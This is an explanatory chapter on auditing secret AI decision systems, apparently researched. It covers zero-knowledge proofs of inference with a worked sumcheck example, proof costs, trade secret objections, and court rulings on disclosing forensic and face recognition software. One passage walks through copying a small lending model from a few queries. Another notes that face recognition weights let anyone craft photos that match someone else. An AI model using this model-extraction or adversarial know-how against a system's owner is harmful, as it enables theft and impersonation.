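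Special hardware can provide something like a continuous inspection. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a protected machine that signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, which anyone can compare with published hashes of the code. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. The lender would have to include its model's weights in what the machine certifies. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that this approach is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

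### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues recommended can also cover a neural network. The commitment fixes the weights, as a hash does, but also lets the lender prove facts about them later. For each score, the lender writes the network's arithmetic as whole-number equations and proves that they all hold.

Much of that arithmetic consists of long sums. Many systems check these without going through the terms one by one, using a method called sumcheck. Suppose the lender claims that four committed numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10.

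1. The lender sends the totals of the first pair and the second pair, 4 and 6. The auditor checks that 4 + 6 = 10 and draws a straight line with the value 4 at position 0 and 6 at position 1.
2. The auditor picks a random position, say 5, where the line has the value 14.
3. The lender extends the original numbers to position 5 in the same way, which gives 3 + 5 × (4 − 3) = 8 and 1 + 5 × (2 − 1) = 6. The auditor checks that 8 + 6 = 14.
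4. The auditor picks another random position, say 3, where the line through 8 and 6 has the value 8 + 3 × (6 − 8) = 2. The lender uses the commitment to prove that its four numbers really do give 2 at these two positions.

To claim a total of 11, the lender would have had to send a false pair in the first step. The line through a false pair meets the true line at no more than one position. Real systems choose among billions of positions or more, so a later check would almost certainly fail. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A zero-knowledge version also masks the numbers that the lender sends.

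### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes little computing, but producing one takes far more than running the model. The table compares three systems for language models, each tested on a single graphics chip.

| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 2.4 seconds (for a 7-billion-weight model) | Yes |
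| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 17 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds | Yes |

The first row combines figures from Xia and colleagues with a measurement in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg puts the cost of Sable's 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally, plus a one-time 39 minutes to commit to the weights, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proof times are falling quickly. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin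 (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Xia and colleagues list a system that takes 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server to prove one run of GPT-2, a language model with about 34,000 times as many weights as the lender's network. The computation required should therefore not stop a lender from proving individual loan decisions.

Most proofs cover only a whole-number version of the model, because rounding complicates proofs as well as replay. Sable's whole-number version of its 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. A lender would have to make its real decisions with the whole-number version, or the proof would cover a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

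Proofs also vary in how much they cover. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default. Sable covers the whole reply, but repeated proofs would eventually leak private weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Song's system works with the original arithmetic and checks random parts of the computation. At its default setting, the system can accept an answer when just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073.

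A much faster method records the whole computation in a hash and then reveals randomly chosen parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that recording took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the revealed parts include some weights, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the network behaves as well as on cryptography.

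For most loan disputes, having an auditor replay the decision under a confidentiality agreement is better than using a zero-knowledge proof. Replay requires no new mathematics, and the auditor can examine the preparation code at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra work if the lender won't show anyone the weights, or if every applicant is to receive a proof with their decision.

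### A verified model can still be wrong

Proof that an organisation followed its rule doesn't show that the rule is right, as with the widows whom BOSCO refused. The lender could commit to a network that refuses 40% of good self-employed borrowers and attach a valid proof to each refusal. If a branch employee typed an income of 2,400 instead of 4,200, the proof would confirm that the network correctly computed 0.57 from the wrong figure. Replay has the same limitation, since it shows only that the model gives the same answer again.

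Accuracy and fairness need separate proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove that a committed language model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. Proving the main parts of one 512-token test took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, depending on the model's size. *FairZK* (2025) does something similar for a measure of fairness, without revealing anything about the weights.

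*ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the idea to banks. A bank would prove to its supervisor that its fair-lending figures meet agreed thresholds, without handing over the model. The figures come from test cases that the bank commits to, so the supervisor still has to ask whether those cases resemble real applicants. The current software also builds the model's weights into the proof program without publishing a separate commitment to them, so the supervisor can't use one to confirm that the figures describe the model that refused a particular applicant.

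## Answering a trade secret objection

A lender asked for its error rates, code or weights will probably reply that they are trade secrets. To qualify, information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it. The holder can show the material to an expert under a protective order without losing trade secret status. A loan applicant can therefore accept that something is a trade secret and still ask for it to be disclosed under such an order.

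### What a competitor would gain from each object

| Object | What a rival lender could do with it | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Learn one applicant's score and the threshold | Weak |
| Evaluation results | Find the kinds of good borrower whom the network refuses, and offer them loans | Weak, because error rates don't show how to build the network |
| Query access | Train an imitation on the answers | Depends on the number of queries and the detail of the answers |
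| Training data | Train its own network on repayment records that took the lender years to collect | Strong for raw records, weak for tables of counts |
| Source code | Copy the choice and preparation of inputs, and save development time | Moderate |
| Weights | Run a copy of the network, if it also has the architecture and preparation code | Strong |

A model is easiest to copy through its answers when it is small and returns exact scores. Suppose a rival queries the three-input lending network from the earlier counterfactual explanation. An applicant with a monthly income of $2,400, debts of $8,000 and an age of 62 gets a score of 0.5695. The rival converts this back with z = ln(score / (1 − score)), which gives 0.28. Raising only the income to $3,400 gives a score of 0.6857, or z = 0.78. The difference of 0.50 is the weight for each $1,000 of income. The rival can find the weights for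 debt and age with two more queries and the constant by subtraction, so four queries are enough to copy the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues used this method in 2016 to copy models hosted on commercial prediction services.

If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the rival has to search for the income at which the answer changes. Finding it to the nearest $10 in a range of about $10,000 takes ten queries, because each answer halves the range. Three such incomes, for applicants with suitably different debts and ages, determine every decision this small model makes, so the rival needs about 30 queries instead of four.

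To copy the lender's full network, which has 3,651 weights, a rival would have to train an imitation on many of its answers. The 87-pair test described earlier takes 174 queries and needs only approvals and refusals, so even a rival who obtained all the answers could make only a crude imitation. Several thousand exact scores would help the rival much more. The lender can therefore reasonably limit the number of queries and withhold exact scores from a test that doesn't need them, but the risk of copying is a poor reason to refuse the test.

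### The case for secrecy and the replies

Companies would spend less on building models if rivals could copy them for free. xAI makes a similar argument against the public summaries that California's AB 2013 requires. The risk of copying is a good reason not to publish a network's weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an expert who doesn't work for a rival. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure rule should treat applicants, the public and competitors separately, because they want different information and would use it differently. They add that competitors sometimes use what they learn to make something better, and that this should count as a public benefit.

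Owners also worry that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" only for behaviour that wins someone a favourable decision they don't deserve. An applicant who learns that a missing phone number lowers the score, and then supplies the number, is avoiding an unjustified refusal. One who learns which false income to report, and then reports it, is gaming the system, but the lender can check payslips.

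Security is a stronger objection for some systems than for others. Anyone with a face recognition network's weights can calculate how to alter a photograph so that it matches someone else. The police therefore have good reason to keep the weights off the internet. A general warning about hackers is less persuasive, and Spain's Supreme Court rejected one when it ordered the release of BOSCO's code. Privacy is mainly an objection to releasing training records, and the owner can often answer it by running the challenger's tests and returning only the totals.

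Any of these reasons can protect an owner who has something to hide, even when the owner gives it sincerely. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore not let the owner decide what to disclose. Their compromise starts with disclosing error rates for each group.

The stakes are highest in criminal trials, where the person asking for disclosure may go to prison. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in these trials. Such a privilege lets its holder withhold even relevant evidence. Trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from taking information unfairly, and a defendant preparing for trial is rarely a rival. Judges can already limit what a defendant's lawyers and experts do with sensitive material, so a privilege adds little protection for the owner, and it can deprive the defendant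 of a defence.

An owner could answer that experts sometimes leak and no order can make them forget what they have read. But civil courts accept that risk in disputes between direct competitors, where the temptation to misuse the material is much greater, so it would be odd to deny a defendant's expert access to a software company's code for that reason.

Many judges have nevertheless sided with the owners. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) cites Wexler's finding that courts in at least five states denied access to information about algorithms on trade secret grounds. It also describes a 2019 case in which New York police used face recognition to find a man who had stolen a pair of socks. When he asked about the software, the prosecutors said an answer would violate trade secret protections.

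### From Loomis to Pickett

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk, and the judge sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer kept secret how it weighed the inputs.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that his risk scores were based on his own answers and on public records, which he could check, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

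Checking the inputs would have let Loomis prove that a recorded conviction belonged to someone else, but not that the tool gave his age too much weight or overestimated the risk posed by people like him. A defendant scored by a neural network would face the same limit if a court applied the same reasoning.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Some of the DNA on them was too scarce or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to both objects. Like New York's DNA software, TrueAllele produces a ratio that compares the suspect with a stranger. It is not a neural network, because people wrote its method into about 170,000 lines of code.

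The defence asked for the code so it could challenge the program at a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. The state replied that 36 validation studies already supported it. The appeal court was not satisfied, because none of the studies had examined whether the code carried out the method correctly. Cybergenetics' co-founder Mark Perlin was an author of six of the seven that had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to Upturn, a group that filed a brief in the case, the version used on Pickett's evidence was also newer than every study. Eighteen other courts had refused to order disclosure, but the New Jersey judges called this body of rulings a "house of cards" because many relied on an early one that rested on Perlin's own testimony and studies.

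The court ordered the state to produce the code under a protective order, partly because reviews of similar programs had found errors, including the hidden function in New York's DNA software. The state argued, and the court agreed, that the errors in another program, STRmix, were first found through testing. STRmix (2021) later complained that some of the briefs in the case had described its product inaccurately. The New York program is therefore better evidence than STRmix that code review finds serious faults.

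One of the court's reasons applies less well to most neural networks. TrueAllele's ratio has no true value to check it against, so the judges thought that examining the code was the closest substitute. Most neural networks produce outputs that can be checked, such as whether two photographs show the same person or whether a borrower will repay. A defendant can measure a face recognition network's errors directly, which makes error rates and test searches more useful than they would have been to Pickett, and the code less useful.

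### Arteaga's thirteen items

The New York police used software to identify Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match" for a robber. He asked New Jersey's prosecutors to disclose thirteen items, and they supplied two. They argued that the rest didn't matter because the software had only suggested a photograph and two witnesses had then identified him. The New Jersey Appellate Division answered that if the software picked the wrong man, the police would show witnesses a set of photographs that didn't include the robber.

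The prosecutors also told Arteaga to demand the material from the New York police himself. The court rejected this because the New York police had run the search for the prosecution and had already supplied some of the results. The court put the burden on the state and ordered it to produce the remaining eleven items.

When Tybear Miles faced a murder charge in the same county, his lawyer copied all thirteen items on Arteaga's list word for word, and the trial judge ordered the state to produce them. The state appealed to New Jersey's highest court, which decided the case on 24 June 2026.

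### What the Miles ruling requires

The police had shown an informant footage of several men near the scene of a fatal shooting. The informant knew one of them as "Fat Daddy" and gave the police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through face recognition software, which returned Miles and several other people. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later picked him out in images recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

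Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that judges should not apply the thirteen items on Arteaga's list as a checklist. The state must identify the face recognition tools it used and explain how it used them. The court called this basic information the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. The table shows what the ruling means for each item.

| Item | Result in Miles |
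|---|---|
| 1. Software's name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Not for now |
| 3. Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Not discussed separately, but not for now if proprietary |
| 4. Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| 5. Results in the federal NIST tests | Disclose |
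| 6. Original photograph used for the search | Disclose |
| 7. Edited copies and a list of the edits | Disclose |
| 8. Matching photograph from the database, with its score or rank | Disclose; partly supplied already |
| 9. Meaning of the scores or ranks | Disclose |
| 10. List of candidates, with scores | Disclose; partly supplied already |
| 11. Database's size, sources, upkeep and access rules | Disclose information about the database, to an extent the court did not specify |
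| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Disclose |
| 13. Analyst's name and training | Disclose |

The state had given Miles the results of what appear to be two searches. In one, he ranked eighth out of ten candidates. In the other, five different photographs of him took the first five places. The difference could come from an edited picture, another database or another version of the software, and items 1, 7 and 11 should show which. His lawyer can also ask the police about the seven candidates who ranked above him, since they are possible suspects.

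The state police said they had no record of any search in the case. Until the prosecutors can say who ran the searches and on what system, nobody can tell which program's error rates or code would be relevant.

The court withheld the source code for three reasons. The trial judge had not asked whether the code was proprietary or whether Miles needed it. Miles had no expert's statement about the particular software, whereas Arteaga had filed a detailed one. And Miles's lawyer told the court, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." Miles can ask for the code again once he has the basic information.

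That seems a sensible order of disclosure, particularly for a neural network, because its source code doesn't show how well it tells faces apart. The thirteen items don't include the weights or the training data, although Arteaga's expert had said that the training data were critical. Item 3 assumes that the software measures named features, such as the distance between the eyes. Modern networks usually turn a face into a list of several hundred numbers, and no single number has to correspond to any such feature.

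The list also leaves out the chance to rerun the search. A defence expert could repeat the search with the unedited picture, or remove the defendant's photographs from the database and see how high the next candidate scores. If a stranger scores nearly as high as the defendant did, the original score is weak evidence. The owner could run both searches without handing over code or weights.

Lesley welcomes the ruling but complains of a "proprietary information loophole" that lets police withhold whatever a vendor calls secret. The complaint is partly right, though the state must still show good cause for secrecy beyond the vendor's label. The court mentioned public documents on error rates but didn't say how to treat unpublished ones. If a vendor's own tests show many false matches in poor footage, the defendant needs those results far more than the code, and the vendor has an obvious reason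 to call them proprietary.

### Proving a need for material nobody has seen

New Jersey's courts use a test from Pickett. The party that wants secrecy must first show that the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific the request is; how a court could protect the owner; and anything else particular to the case.

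Requiring defendants to show why the code matters can easily become circular, because they may be unable to do so without having read it. Claimants in civil cases face the same problem, which Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". In Miles, the state's police chiefs argued in a brief (NJSACOP, 2025) that disclosure should depend on such a showing, since the software had "played only a minimal role in the investigation". The defendant would have trouble disputing that without knowing how the police had used the software.

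The courts have not required anyone to find a fault before obtaining disclosure. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had found the hidden function in New York's DNA software but had not seen TrueAllele's code. His 24-page statement explained what kinds of error such programs contain, which documents would reveal them and why the published studies would not. Arteaga's expert explained which facts about the software determined whether its result was reliable. But in an earlier case about software that compares bullets, the appeal court cancelled an order to disclose the algorithms because nothing in the record showed why the defence experts needed them.

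A challenger should therefore name the question that the material would answer and explain why less sensitive material can't answer it. Just asking for the algorithm "to test for bias" would probably fail. The self-employed loan applicant could instead explain that the lender's report gives only an overall error rate, that the applicant's expert needs the scores and outcomes of past self-employed borrowers to calculate the error rate for that group, and that the lender can remove the names.

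An expert can use the basic disclosures in Miles to write this kind of request, which helps to break the circle. If the software version is five years old, for example, the expert can look up how it performed in federal tests and explain what remains unknown. An expert statement can also help more than one defendant. The Public Defender's office gave the court in Miles a copy of the one from Arteaga's case. But someone still has to adapt the statement to the software in the new case, and a defendant without public funding has to pay for that before knowing whether it will help.

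Some faults give no outward sign. Before anyone read the code of New York's DNA software, no defendant could have named the function that dropped data, so a strict version of the test would have kept that function hidden. Judges can allow for this by accepting faults in comparable systems as evidence of need, as the court did in Pickett. Cofone and Strandburg's presumption would also help, because the owner would have to justify further secrecy if error rates differed greatly between groups.

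### Ways to inspect a secret and what they cost

| Arrangement | Who sees the material | What it costs the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | The challenger's lawyers and experts | Freedom to share what they find, and some choice of expert |
| Secure review room | An expert, usually on the owner's computer | Time, tools and privacy |
| Court-appointed expert | One expert who answers to the judge | Control over which questions the expert asks |
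| Review by the judge alone | The judge | The chance to answer what the owner tells the judge |
| Vetted auditor | An expert working under a contract or for a regulator | Usually, an answer about their own case |

Protective orders vary greatly, and Pickett's case shows how an owner can use their terms to make access worthless. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert see the code, but only under supervision, with handwritten notes, and without running the program. The state also insisted on an automatic payment of $1,000,000 if anyone mishandled the material, even by accident, and on $3,000,000 of insurance. Adams doubted that any expert would accept all liability for a breach.

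Perlin himself estimated that a person could read about ten lines an hour. At that rate, 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half working years. At a hypothetical fee of $300 an hour, the review would cost the defence $5.1 million. A real reviewer would read selectively and run the program to find the parts that matter, but the terms prevented this.

The New Jersey Appellate Division found no case with terms as rigid as these. It pointed to a model order used in the federal court for Northern California, which handles some of the most valuable patent disputes in the world. That order lets experts print parts of the code and requires no automatic payment. Pickett's lawyers had proposed that the expert work on a computer supplied by Cybergenetics, with permission to use software and take screenshots. Anyone with an interest in a competing product would be barred, and anyone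 who broke the order on purpose would face civil and criminal penalties. The court called these protections reasonable and left the final terms to the trial judge.

A challenger who accepts a protective order may have to keep quiet about a fault that affects other people. The code of New York's DNA software became public only after the news organisation ProPublica obtained a further order for its release. The challenger should ask for a term in the protective order that lets their expert report serious faults to a regulator or to other defendants' lawyers.

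A secure review room can work for a neural network if the expert can run the network there, with the preparation code, a set of test cases and familiar software. The expert should also be able to work without the owner watching, so that the owner can't learn from the tests what the challenger suspects.

A court-appointed expert can save a poor challenger money if the court or the owner pays. The one in the Vienna credit score case was useful, but such an expert answers the court's questions and may never test the effect of the missing phone number unless the challenger can suggest it. The challenger should therefore ask to comment on the expert's instructions and to question the expert afterwards.

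Review by the judge alone is the least burdensome option, but it is often the least effective. A judge can decide whether a document contains other people's names or whether a list of inputs includes age, but few judges can tell whether a network scores self-employed borrowers too low. The challenger also can't correct a misleading explanation that only the judge hears. Such review works better as a step towards disclosure, as in the EU's credit score case, than as a substitute for it.

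Some auditors negotiate access with the owner instead of getting it through a court. An embedded evaluator, for instance, works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as its staff. The contract determines how much outsiders learn. A company that can veto a report can hide any finding, but it has much less control if it can only remove narrowly defined secrets, especially if the evaluator may say that something is missing and describe its importance. The company's right to delay publication can also matter, because a challenger may have only a few weeks to appeal.

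Even a complete report from such an evaluator would seldom settle an individual dispute. A test of whether a chatbot helps with hacking doesn't show whether an employer's use of it was fair to a particular job candidate. A challenger can quote a relevant finding but usually can't tell the evaluator what to test.

### When the owner refuses or the prosecutor cannot deliver

Arteaga won an order for the material but did not get it. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they could not supply the details, largely because the match had been made by the New York police, who are outside New Jersey's jurisdiction. They had not said this on appeal. By then, Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He had two children and did not want to stay in jail to continue the fight, so he pleaded guilty.

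Arteaga's case helped others. He told the New Jersey Monitor that another prisoner had hugged him in a courthouse cell and said he was going home because of the ruling. But a lawyer in the Public Defender's office said that prosecutors were still telling defendants to seek the information themselves. Some vendors also make their customers sign agreements not to disclose it.

A court has the most power over a side that refuses disclosure when that side wants to use the program's result at trial. The state needed TrueAllele's result against Pickett, so it risked losing that evidence if it withheld the code. Police who use face recognition only to find a suspect don't need to show the jury the match, so excluding the match does little to weaken their case. The Appellate Division refused to exclude the witnesses' identifications of Arteaga on the ground that they were products of untested software.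 In Miles, the court left the remedy for any further failure to disclose to the trial judge.

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has the same gap. American rule-makers published it for comment in August 2025, so on the normal timetable it cannot take effect before December 2027. When a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the standards for expert testimony, including whether the method is reliable and suits the facts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule could help someone if a bank offers a network's fraud score as proof against them. It would not have helped Arteaga, because the prosecution planned to offer the witnesses and not the software's output, and the rule contains no duty to disclose code or weights.

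When public bodies buy the software, they can prevent some refusals by making the vendor agree to supply error rates, search records and test access in any later dispute. A legislature can make such terms unnecessary by barring trade secret objections. According to Lesley, Idaho does this for the tools that assess defendants' risk before trial, and gives defendants access to all the documents, data and records behind them. If the rule also covered face recognition, defendants would not have to prove a particularised need for the code, although the police would still have to keep the material and be able to obtain it from other agencies.

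Katyal proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers inside companies. An employee may know about a fault that no outsider has reason to suspect. A 2016 federal law already protects Americans who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This helps when an employee comes forward, but a challenger can't count on that happening.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives defendants a stronger reason to disclose evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products, including software and AI systems, that reach the market after that date. A person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and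 it can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential when they are used in the case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the harm and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

Plausibility should be easier to show than a particularised need, and the presumption gives an owner a reason to hand over even embarrassing evidence. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient harmed by a faulty sepsis model might be able to use it, while someone who lost only money because a lender refused them a loan could not.

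Regulators can get material that individuals can't. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives them access to documentation and datasets, which can include remote access through a programming interface. Regulators must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so a lender can't refuse them access merely because the material is secret.

Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act can complain to such an authority without hiring an expert. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply to credit scoring in December 2027, the applicant refused at 0.57 could send the authority the decision record and any evidence about other self-employed borrowers. The authority could then examine the training and test data the lender had withheld. The applicant would have no right to see those data and would still have to ask a court or the lender to reverse the refusal.
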